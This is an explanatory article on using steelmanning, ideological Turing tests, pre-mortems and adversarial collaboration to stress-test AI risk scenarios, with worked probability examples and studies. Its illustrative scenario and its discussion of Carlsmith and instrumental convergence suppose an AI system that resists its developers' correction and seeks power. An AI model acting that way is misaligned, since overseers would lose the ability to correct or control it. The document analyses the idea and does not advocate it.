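# Adversarial collaboration, steelmanning and ideological Turing tests for stress-testing AI scenarios

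## What it means to test an AI scenario against its opponents

An AI scenario describes a sequence of future events involving advanced AI, which its author presents as possible, likely or instructive. Governments use scenarios to plan, and researchers use them to explain a danger or make a prediction concrete. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes the usual practice in foresight work as writing several plausible narratives that start from different assumptions, so that readers consider a range of futures instead of fixing on one.

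A scenario can persuade the people who wrote it but seem weak to its strongest opponents. Steelmanning, the ideological Turing test, the pre-mortem and adversarial collaboration are four structured ways to bring in those opponents' objections. The example below illustrates these methods and is not a prediction.

1. A company automates most of its AI research.
2. AI progress accelerates sharply as a result.
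3. The resulting system has goals that its developers did not intend.
4. The system resists its developers' attempts to correct it.
5. The system gains enough power to cause a catastrophe.

Researchers have made similar arguments at much greater length. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argues from six premises. The first is that by 2070 it becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them. There are strong incentives to build them. Safe versions prove much harder to build than unsafe versions that still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. That loss is an existential catastrophe, by which Carlsmith means the destruction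 of humanity's long-term potential. He relies less than some writers on very rapid progress, and none of his premises corresponds to step 2 of the example.

### Possible, likely, or a mechanism

Someone who publishes the five steps could be making at least three claims, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

The author may mean only that the sequence of events is possible. An opponent then has to show that one step cannot happen, or that two steps cannot happen together. Showing that the story is improbable does not refute the claim. But a great many things are possible, so a critic may do better to ask whether the scenario is worth considering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under its authors' direction, answers that question with an approach from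 defence planning. Planners prepare for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, such as a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how probable they are. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises the usefulness of the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it says explores possible worlds without focusing on what the state would need to be able to do in them.

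A stronger claim is that the sequence is likely. Improbability is the right objection to this claim, which can be tested by assigning probabilities to the steps, comparing the story with rival futures and, in time, checking it against events. Adding detail makes a story less probable, even if it makes it more vivid. A story in which a company automates its research in March 2029 is less probable than one in which it does so at some point that year. The test also depends on how likely the author claims the sequence is. The stated goal of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the automation of AI research, was "predictive accuracy", yet one of its authors suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A critic who shows that progress will probably be slower has refuted the story as a best guess, but not as a fast case worth considering.

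Finally, the author may want to show a mechanism, meaning how one thing would cause another under certain conditions. The dates and the company in the example then matter much less than the link between steps 3 and 4, which is the claim that a system with unintended goals would resist correction. The standard argument for this claim is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of the thesis, and that its leading defences, including a set of mathematical theorems about power-seeking, do not establish that version. If he is right, the sequence remains possible, but readers lose their main reason to expect step 4 to follow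 step 3.

### Putting numbers on the steps

A probability forecast is a person's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely a defined event is, usually by a deadline. One outcome seldom shows whether the forecast was good, since events rated at 10% should sometimes happen. Researchers therefore judge forecasters over many questions and check, for instance, whether events rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time.

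A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event, assuming another has happened. For step 2, it is the probability of a sharp acceleration, assuming a company has already automated most of its AI research. If no company ever does so, nobody can score the forecast. Conditional forecasts are useful here because the probability of the whole sequence is the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 given step 1, times the probability of step 3 given steps 1 and 2, and so on.

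Suppose two readers give forecasts for the period up to 2050. All the figures are invented.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Concerned reader | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Company automates most of its AI research | 80% | 55% |
| 2. Progress accelerates sharply | 70% | 45% |
| 3. System has unintended goals | 60% | 35% |
| 4. System resists correction | 60% | 35% |
| 5. System gains enough power for a catastrophe | 50% | 25% |
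| All five (product) | 10.1% | 0.76% |

The readers' estimates differ by 25 percentage points at every step, and neither reader treats any step as certain or absurd. Their conclusions still differ by a factor of 13 because the ratios between their estimates multiply. The same 25-point gap makes a larger ratio where the estimates are low, since 50% is twice 25% but 80% is only about one and a half times 55%. An argument that persuaded the skeptic would therefore change the total most at a step with low estimates. If the skeptic adopted the concerned reader's estimate at step 5 alone, the skeptic's total would double to 1.5%, while the same change at step 1 would raise it only to 1.1%.

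Actual disagreements can be far wider. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a 2023 study in which the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20% and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. To produce that gap over five steps, the concerned group's probability would have to be nearly three times the skeptical group's at every step.

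Waiting will not settle the matter either. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, the concerned reader's penalty is about 0.01 and the skeptic's is close to zero. Such a small difference on one question is very weak evidence of who reasoned better.

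Carlsmith did this exercise in earnest. He gave his six premises 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he put low and high figures into the same chain, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%. He also listed ways in which such a chain can mislead, and all of them apply to the five steps:

- People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true. By step 5 the reader should be picturing a world in which a system has already resisted correction. Someone who is still picturing today's world will probably give too low a figure.
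- People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to drag the total down.
- The catastrophe could happen even if a step fails. A system might gain power slowly, with no sharp acceleration at step 2, and the product leaves that route out.

Merging steps doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a short argument can hide how many things have to go right for it to hold. Carlsmith checked his estimate by rebuilding his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this removed much bias, since he was by then used to thinking in six. Other authors divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto his premises but rewords them, and one of its claims concerns whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Two people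 can therefore disagree about the overall probability partly because they divided the argument into different steps.

People also disagree about who should supply the numbers. Many studies use superforecasters, generalist forecasters who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the project's findings. Superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. It is much less clear whether their skill carries over to unprecedented technology several decades away, and people who distrust their low estimates of AI risk often raise this objection.

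An overall forecast on its own has limited value for policy, whoever supplies it. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that figure. They therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how the forecast would differ under another level of investment or after a diplomatic agreement.

### Why friendly critics and public debates miss errors

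Suppose the author of the five steps sends a draft to colleagues who all share the author's belief that automated research would speed up progress. They may argue over whether the speed-up would be threefold or tenfold, and the draft will improve on that point. They are less likely to ask whether progress might be limited by something automated researchers cannot speed up, such as the supply of chips or experiments that take months, so a mistaken assumption they all share could remain in the draft.

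Carlsmith saw this problem in his own work. He wrote that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, and that he expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could not easily correct. This is one author's report about himself, and it does not measure how many errors go unnoticed in such company. However, Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. A scenario's author needs a reader who rejects the particular assumption at issue, and that reader may be a close colleague. The RAND researchers still want influential forecasting models to receive more formal adversarial scrutiny, of the kind that climate models receive, from institutions independent of the organisations whose future is in question.

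Public debate brings in people who disagree, but it rewards them for winning over an audience. If the audience doesn't know the best version of the opposing view, a worse version is easier to beat. A skeptic can get a laugh by describing a computer that wakes up and hates people, but this doesn't rebut step 3, which requires only a training process that produced goals nobody wanted, not consciousness or hatred. Similarly, speakers concerned about AI can choose to answer the claim that someone will simply pull the plug. A more careful skeptic would say that developers will see unintended goals in weaker systems first, and will have both time and commercial reasons to fix them.

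Even specialists may not recognise the strong version of an argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Those who knew the idea better were somewhat less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests as one explanation that public discussion often presents "cartoonish versions" of the concerns, which is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited replied, and the weak correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

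### The four methods

Each method changes what a critic, or the author acting as critic, has to do.

A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument that someone can build, even if the people who hold that view would put it differently. To test the five-step argument this way, its author would write out the best case that developers catch unintended goals early, then check whether the figure for step 3 still holds.

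An ideological Turing test measures how well someone understands a view they reject. They argue for that view, and they pass if judges cannot tell them from people who sincerely hold it. For an AI scenario, the author would write as a skeptic alongside real skeptics, and judges would try to identify the author.

A pre-mortem tests a plan or forecast by having people assume that it has already failed and write down why. For example, participants might suppose that it is 2050, that a company automated its research long ago and that no catastrophe followed, and then explain what happened.

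In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about facts choose a test together and settle in advance what each result would mean for their views. The two readers in the table might choose a way to measure how much automated research speeds up progress, and write down beforehand how much each result would change their figures for step 2. They could do this for the early steps, where evidence can arrive in time to be useful. For step 5, the direct evidence would be the catastrophe itself, so they would have to find an earlier event that bears on that step.

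## Steelmanning: stating the strongest version of an opposing view

To steelman an opposing view is to build the strongest possible case for it. The term reverses "straw man", a weak version of an argument that a critic attacks in place of the real one. A scenario's author can steelman an objection alone in an afternoon, without finding anyone who holds it. Steelmanning therefore takes the least effort of the four methods, but there may be nobody present to point out a misunderstanding.

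Critics can also make opponents look foolish while quoting them correctly. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) calls this a "weak man". The critic picks the worst argument that opponents actually make, refutes it and implies that the rest are no better. In the paper's example, a supporter of local food gives several reasons for it, including farming methods and the local economy. A critic answers that local food saves little fuel in transport, and dismisses the whole movement. An author who gathers skeptical remarks about AI from social media and answers each one accurately could do the same without noticing.

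### Charity, Rapoport's rules and the opponent's approval

Steelmanning resembles an older idea in philosophy, the principle of charity, by which a listener interprets a speaker's words so that they come out reasonable. Neil Wilson, who named the principle in the late 1950s, imagined a man called Charles who says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a point of Latin grammar and married Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to take "Caesar" to mean whoever makes the most of these claims true. That person is Julius Caesar, so Charles is wrong about the marriage. A charitable listener works out whom Charles meant but keeps his mistake as part of what he said, whereas someone steelmanning Charles would drop the claim about the marriage.

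Scholars of argumentation use the principle of charity more generously. In *The Paradox of Charity*, Lewiński describes their version as adopting the strongest plausible interpretation of what an arguer said. He criticises that version and defends the one used in the philosophy of language. The version he criticises comes close to steelmanning, but it is limited to what the speaker could plausibly have meant, whereas a steelman can rest on evidence the speaker has never seen.

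The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out a stricter procedure in his book *Intuition Pumps* (2013), and credited it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reproduces his four rules, which in outline are these:

1. Restate the other person's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points of agreement, especially any that few other people share.
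3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

Dennett was working from memory of letters he had lost. In a note quoted in RationalWiki's *Rapoport's Rules*, he traces the rules to works that Rapoport published in 1960 and 1961, and says that Rapoport credited the first rule to the psychologist Carl Rogers. The Marginalian's *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication* (2025) describes a 1951 talk in which Rogers addressed the subject. He proposed that people in an argument should speak only after restating the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately, and to that speaker's satisfaction" (quoted by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy).

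Under Rogers's rule and the first of Rapoport's, the opponent decides whether the restatement is good enough, but nobody has that role in steelmanning. In *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, Dennett admits that a critic can't always get the opponent's thanks, but says that is the goal. He came close with Robert Kane, whose account of free will he rejects. Kane read Dennett's draft chapter and called its treatment of his view "extensive and generally fair".

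The opponent's approval is good evidence that a restatement is faithful but weaker evidence that the argument is strong, since people can like bad arguments for their own views. Dennett also claims that opponents listen better to a critic who has followed the rules, though he found some opponents "less cordial" than Kane. The research on this is mixed. According to the encyclopedia article *Rogerian argument*, studies of role reversal, in which people argue the other side's case, found that its effect depends on the issue and the situation.

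### Three versions of one objection

One objection is that experiments and real-world feedback will hold back automated research. It concerns step 2 of the five-step example, the sharp acceleration, which the concerned reader put at 70%. Suppose she takes "sharply" to mean ten times faster. All the figures below are invented.

A weak version of the objection is that AI systems can't do research because they have no hands. The concerned reader can easily answer that much AI research consists of writing code and training models on computers, which software can do. She leaves step 2 at 70%, and may even feel surer of it because she has answered an objection.

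People who hold the objection would probably endorse a more careful version, which is that progress will speed up much less than the number of automated researchers suggests because, however fast they think, they still have to wait for training runs to finish and for users to try the results. Suppose one cycle of research takes ten weeks, of which people work for six and wait for experiments for four. If automation makes the work 20 times faster, the work takes 0.3 weeks but the cycle still takes 4.3, so research goes only 2.3 times faster. Even if the work were instant, the four weeks of waiting would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: if a share *s* of a process cannot go any faster, the whole process cannot speed up by more than a factor of 1/*s*.

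The concerned reader replies that automated researchers would also choose their experiments better and so need fewer of them. But to make research ten times faster, they would have to cut the waiting from four weeks to 0.7 weeks, a reduction of more than 80%. She decides this is possible but harder than she had assumed, and lowers her estimate for step 2 to 60%.

To build a steelman, she looks for premises that would defeat her own reply. One is that small experiments often fail to predict the results of large ones, so clever choices cannot replace long training runs. Another is that researchers find the easy improvements first, so each improvement takes a bigger experiment than the last, while new chip factories take years to build. If both premises are true, the waiting could get longer.

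| | Work | Waiting | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 |
| Work 20 times faster | 0.3 weeks | 4 weeks | 4.3 weeks | 2.3 |
| The same, with far fewer experiments | 0.3 weeks | 0.7 weeks | 1 week | 10 |
| The same, with bigger experiments | 0.3 weeks | 8 weeks | 8.3 weeks | 1.2 |

She is unsure of both premises but can't dismiss them, so she lowers her probability for step 2 to 40%. Her probability for the whole sequence started at 10.1%, fell to 8.6% after the version that skeptics would endorse, and is 5.8% after the steelman.

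The skeptic who first raised the objection may never have thought of the added premises, and might reject one. Perhaps the skeptic thinks small experiments are very informative and slow customers are the real obstacle. The steelman would then misrepresent the skeptic's view, but it would still weaken step 2 if its premises were true. The concerned reader now knows to find out how well small training runs predict large ones.

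### When the repair removes the disagreement

Suppose instead that the concerned reader had written a steelman in which experiments slow automated research at first and the acceleration arrives two years late. She finds this very reasonable because she already believes in the acceleration and has only moved its date, but the skeptic denied that there would be any sharp acceleration. She keeps her figure for step 2 at 70% and now thinks she has considered the best case against it.

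Steelmanning fails mainly when the restater keeps repairing a view until it is one she already holds. She will find this hard to notice, because premises she shares will look stronger to her than premises she rejects. The people whose views are restated do notice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

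Repairing an argument can also be unfair to people who criticised the original. Aikin and Casey call a misleading improvement an "iron man". In one of their cases, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer correctly said that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes had fallen overall under Reagan. That is a better claim, but Cantor hadn't made it, and it made an accurate interviewer look ill-informed. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* describes the general problem in its abstract, saying that an analyst who is charitable to one party "easily becomes uncharitable to the other". In the AI example, someone might rebut the claim that AI systems can't do research without hands, and then be told that the skeptics "really meant" that experiments take time.

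Aikin and Casey still see good reasons to improve an opponent's argument. People are more likely to reach the truth by arguing against a strong opponent, and if they can't find one, they may have to construct one. Aikin and Casey object when the improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful, when more important issues need the time, when the attention encourages more bad arguments, or when the improvement makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man. A scenario's author can avoid this last problem by labelling the steelman as their own work and keeping the original claim and its rebuttal in the text.

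### Bensinger and Davis on which skill matters more

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have argued over whether steelmanning deserves its good reputation. Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, recommends that people mostly try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, with the aim of understanding the substance of a view rather than imitating its jargon. He accepts steelmanning as a "useful niche skill" for thinking up new arguments.

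Bensinger's central reason is that what a person believes is a question of fact. If someone replaces a mistaken belief with a better one, the mistake becomes harder to notice and the person harder to understand. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, as saying that steelmen usually turn out weaker than the arguments they replace, and that it is false to pretend an opponent has a good argument when they don't. Bensinger thinks even less of "charity", because people use the word both for being friendly and for describing a view accurately.

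Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that he is usually much more interested in understanding the world than in understanding other people's models of it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think it worth his time to learn how. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test on his views before they tell him he is wrong. But he wants to repair flawed criticisms of his ideas, because the repaired version may expose a real weakness that he would miss by rebutting the original. Programmers do this routinely when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, had earlier given the similar reason that other people know useful things and he wants to "steal from them like a greedy man".

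Bensinger's central premise is true, but its importance depends on the task. Anyone who reports what skeptics think, or negotiates with them, has to get their beliefs right. The person who wrote the five steps wants to know whether research will accelerate, so a skeptic's errors about that matter much less. One commenter on Davis's post makes roughly this distinction, and suggests using steelmanning for positions and the ideological Turing test for dealing with particular people.

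The claim that steelmen are usually weaker is more damaging, because it applies even to an author who cares only about the truth. If the skeptic has run large AI experiments and the author hasn't, the author may "repair" the argument by removing its best part. The evidence for "usually" is thin, since Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were describing their own experience and nobody counted cases. Davis concedes that some people build worse arguments while believing that they are improving them, and he calls the ideological Turing test a "crucial remedy" for this, though he still considers it niche. But people who make this error don't know they are making it, so they can't tell when they need the remedy, which is a good reason to check routinely.

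Yudkowsky's other claim, about pretending that an opponent has a good argument, applies only when an author falsely attributes an argument to the opponent. An author who writes "here is a better argument than the one skeptics gave" isn't pretending that the skeptics made it. Bensinger himself finds steelmanning more transparent than charity for this reason.

Davis's preference for studying the world directly works well for extrasensory perception, which he already has strong reasons to reject, but less well for subjects on which informed people disagree, such as AI. An opponent's beliefs about such subjects are themselves evidence about the world, and someone who misunderstands them loses that evidence. Davis is right that critics shouldn't have to pass a test before they speak, since a critic who has misread half of a scenario may still have found its worst error. But this objection applies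 more to Dennett's fourth rule than to Bensinger, who asks only that people try to pass.

The comparison with programming also supports less than Davis wants. When a programmer alters a colleague's suggestion, the colleague can object, and both can run the code. An author who steelmans alone has neither check. The comparison fits conversation better. One commenter on Bensinger's post recalls arguing about free will for over an hour with a religious person, who turned out to accept the commenter's main point in religious terms. The commenter thinks an earlier steelman from the other side would have revealed the common ground.

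Neither Bensinger nor Davis cites an experiment, and it remains unclear which skill is useful more often. Someone testing an AI scenario can use both, but should first get a version of the objection that skeptics accept. This makes it harder to revise the objection until the disagreement disappears. Strengthening that version then guards against the opposite mistake of feeling safe after rebutting only the argument that skeptics happened to give.

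### Reconstructing the arguments of AI-risk skeptics

Skeptics of AI risk have made many of their arguments in interviews and blog posts, which leave little room to state premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that develops the skeptical case systematically, so they reconstructed three common arguments. They write that they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy", and they do not attribute the premises to any particular critic. Like a steelman, these reconstructions do not rely on endorsement from the people who hold the view.

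One of the three is the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and draws political leaders towards laws about future systems. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion, that it does distract from them, follows logically.

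Swoboda and colleagues then question the premises. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the increase. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and worried people. Even if such talk did raise investment, the extra money could pay for work on present harms. They also point out that academics, politicians and many others, not only executives, signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk from AI.

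Setting out the premises makes the argument much easier to examine, but a steelman could go further. The first premise asserts all four effects together, so a critic who refutes one has refuted the premise as written, although Swoboda and colleagues do discuss the effects separately. A skeptic could drop the claim about investment and argue only that legislators have limited time, and that working on hypothetical systems leaves them less of it for biased or intrusive systems already in use. The objections about ChatGPT and investment don't apply to this version, and answering it would require evidence of how legislators spend their time.

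Even the improved argument would not change any figure in the five-step example, because it concerns what people should discuss. All five steps could come true even if discussing them had done harm. In a 2024 interview, Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute professor whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, said that the focus on existential threats takes attention away from more important problems. She also said that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, a separate point that bears directly on step 3.

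In the passage they quote, she gave no reasons for the second point, so a steelman would have to supply some. One possible reason is that developers train AI systems on human writing and judgments, so a system capable enough to be dangerous would have learned what people value. The concerned reader would answer that a system can know what people value without acting on it. The two sides would then be arguing about what training produces, which is the right subject for step 3.

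A writer who explains skeptics by their motives never gets that far. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserve full attention and that he doubted many speculative predictions. Someone could reply that Meta builds AI and would gain from lighter regulation. That interest is a reason to check his factual claims carefully, but it isn't evidence for or against any of the five steps. Critics of the existential-risk debate also explain their opponents by motive. Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru, one of the most prominent critics, regards talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

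Another commenter on Bensinger's post offers a less hostile explanation, suggesting that people who find the first arguments for AI risk unconvincing tend not to read further, so those who know the arguments best are mostly people who found them plausible from the start. The commenter concludes that skeptics' objections may contain insights nobody has developed, and that others should steelman those objections or pay reasonable skeptics to engage with the arguments in much more depth.

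## The ideological Turing test: stating a view so that its holders recognise it

An author who has written out a skeptic's objection still needs to check whether skeptics would recognise it. In an ideological Turing test, judges read the author's version alongside versions written by skeptics and try to tell which one is the author's.

The name comes from the imitation game that Alan Turing described in 1950. As *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) summarises the rules, a human interrogator exchanges text with a person and a machine at the same time, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably identify the person. Turing proposed the game because he thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer. The ideological version replaces the similarly vague question of how well people understand their opponents.

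### Caplan's challenge to Krugman

Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, claimed in an interview that liberals can explain conservative views because they listen to conservatives. He said that fierce opponents of Keynesian economics, which favours government spending in a slump, can't explain it: "They can't get it remotely right." Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied by proposing the ideological Turing test in a June 2011 post on the economics site Econlib.

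Caplan believed that Krugman had it backwards, at least for academics. He wrote that nobody could get a doctorate in economics from Princeton, where he had studied, without learning the basic Keynesian arguments, but that a liberal could easily get one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. He proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians and libertarian readers. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. Voters who guessed at random would identify each man about one time in six.

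He added that a fair comparison would match scholars with other scholars in the same field. One reader of the post pointed out that Caplan had cut the words "In my experience" from Krugman's claim, which made it sound bolder. Another suspected that people with minority views would have an advantage, since they are surrounded by the majority's views. Krugman didn't take the bet, so their disagreement was never tested.

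### How to run the test

Suppose the concerned reader from the five-step example wants to know whether she understands people who doubt step 2, the sharp acceleration. She could run the test like this:

1. An organiser recruits people who sincerely doubt step 2. Some of them will write and the others will judge.
2. The organiser writes questions that call for reasons, such as "What would you have to see in the next two years to expect a sharp acceleration?"
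3. The concerned reader and the sincere skeptics answer the same questions within the same word limit. She writes as a skeptic, and the skeptics write honestly.
4. The organiser removes the names and gives each judge two sets of answers in random order, one by her and one by a real skeptic.
5. Each judge picks the set they think is sincere.
6. The organiser counts the correct picks and compares the total with a threshold that everyone agreed beforehand.

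The judges should hold the view themselves. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it much easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives, who know what conservatives actually argue.

A simpler standard is that the opponent approves your summary, as in the first of Rapoport's rules. An opponent who knows who wrote the summary may approve it out of politeness or reject it out of dislike, and blind judging prevents both. But a blind judge only chooses between two answers, whereas an opponent can point to the sentence that is wrong, which is more useful to someone revising a scenario. A summary can also be accurate without sounding like a believer wrote it. A skeptic might approve "skeptics expect slow experiments to limit the speed of research", but a judge in an imitation game would immediately take its writer for an impostor.

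### What 12 correct picks out of 20 would mean

Suppose 20 judges each see one pair. If they can't tell the difference and each guesses independently, they will average 10 correct picks. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely combinations of right and wrong picks, and 21,700 of them have 15 or more right. Guessing would therefore produce a result that high only about 2% of the time, so 15 or more correct picks is good evidence that the judges can detect the imitator.

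| Correct picks | Chance of at least this many if judges guess | Chance of at least this many if judges are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 98% |
| 12 | 25% | 89% |
| 14 | 6% | 61% |
| 15 | 2% | 42% |

If the judges make 12 correct picks, the concerned reader has neither failed nor passed. Judges who were guessing would make 12 or more correct picks a quarter of the time, and judges who can spot her 70% of the time would make 12 or fewer in about 23% of such tests. A 95% confidence interval for the judges' true success rate runs from about 36% to 81%.

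A score below 15 should therefore not count as a pass. Judges who are right 70% of the time fall short of 15 more often than they reach it, so a small test can make a mediocre imitator look hard to detect. To show that the imitator is hard to detect, the organiser should first decide what success rate for the judges is low enough, say under 60%, and then collect enough judgments to rule out anything higher. If the judges are guessing, about 150 judgments give an 80% chance of ruling it out.

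These figures are valid only if the judges err independently. If all 20 see the same pair and share a false belief about skeptics, they may all pick the same answer, and the number of correct answers will be 0 or 20 even though none of them can tell who is sincere. An organiser can reduce this problem by using several imitators and several sincere writers and giving judges different pairs.

### Public trials on religion and diet

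Leah Libresco, who blogged about religion and philosophy, ran the first well-known public trial in 2011. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, fifteen atheists and Christians answered four questions as atheists and then four as Christians. Readers rated each entry on a four-point scale from "Atheist" to "Christian", and Libresco chose the winners using only the ratings of readers who held the view in question. She posted the atheist results on Patheos, and the Christian ones in Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012). The figures below are the percentages of judges who thought an entry sincere. The last row comes from her second test, which she reported in Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012).

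| Round | Best imitator | Best sincere writer | Worst sincere writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, as atheists (1,133 atheist judges) | 94% | 71% | 36% |
| 2011, as Christians (93 Christian judges) | 78% | 76% | 30% |
| 2012, as Christians (number of judges varied) | 68% | 88% | 21% |

In the first round, three Christians posing as atheists convinced more atheist judges than any real atheist did. Libresco writes in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* that one Catholic did well because many atheist judges were sure that no Christian would enjoy a particular webcomic. She also blames herself for asking the would-be atheists boring questions with answers that were easy to guess, so the result may not show that the Christians understood atheism well.

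For the second test she wrote stranger questions, and sincere Christians took the top three places in the Christian round. Better questions may explain the change, but the writers and judges were also different. She also gave each entry its own survey that year. *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (Patheos, 2012) reports that participation fell steeply as readers got tired, so the people who judged the last entries may have been unusually keen.

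The vegetarianism test of 2015 had a cleaner design. Members of the LessWrong forum wrote the entries, and *Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!* explains that one coin flip decided whether an entry came from a vegetarian or an omnivore and another decided whether it was genuine. Judges then gave a probability that each entry was genuine, so an organiser can score them with the Brier score. One judge was right on four of the eight entries where he leaned 60/40 and on two of the four where he leaned 70/30. His average penalties were 0.26 and 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

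Joshua Fox tried the test as a live game at LessWrong meetups in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem, and described it in his 2018 playtest report, *Ideological Turing Test*. He found that the audience can't usefully guess a speaker's view if it already knows it. Guessing works when the audience doesn't know, but topics where people don't know each other's views tend to be less controversial and so less interesting.

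### Larger studies of mutual understanding

Bloggers' readers are unusual people, but researchers have since run the test on much larger samples. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 study that asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or why they were Republicans. The researchers assigned the party at random, so about half the writers had to lie, and offered a bonus to those who convinced most readers. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned money for correctly guessing whether the writers were sincere. They did no better than chance, even on statements about their own party.

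Readers called statements real too often, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Writers couldn't predict which statements would convince people, which is a good reason not to rely on an author's impression of having understood the skeptics. A statistical model trained on the text could tell real statements from fake ones about 70% of the time, so the two kinds did differ in ways that human readers missed.

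The hundred-word statements also gave judges little to go on. One reader of the study objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican", that a paragraph isn't much harder, and that a proper Turing test would let judges ask questions. The researchers agreed that longer statements or live questioning might expose more fakes, but thought questioning might also make sincere people look suspicious.

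Other researchers have asked people how far they agree with statements of their own view, without revealing which side wrote them. An Econlib post describes an early example from 1972, in which Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked student "hawks" and "doves" on the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Other hawks then rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by hawks, and other doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks.

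In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) applied the same approach to British disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They asked 600 people for three reasons each side might give, and 1,200 others rated how much they agreed with those reasons. An imitated reason passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 71% of imitated reasons passed on veganism, 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines. Because the threshold was an average, some sincere reasons must have fallen below it too. Brand and colleagues leave open whether these pass rates are surprisingly high or low.

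They found no sign that holders of minority views did better, contrary to what Caplan's reader had suspected. More surprisingly, people who said they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. These habits were self-reported, and people may discuss a topic often but badly. Still, a scenario's author shouldn't assume that years of arguing with skeptics have taught them what skeptics think.

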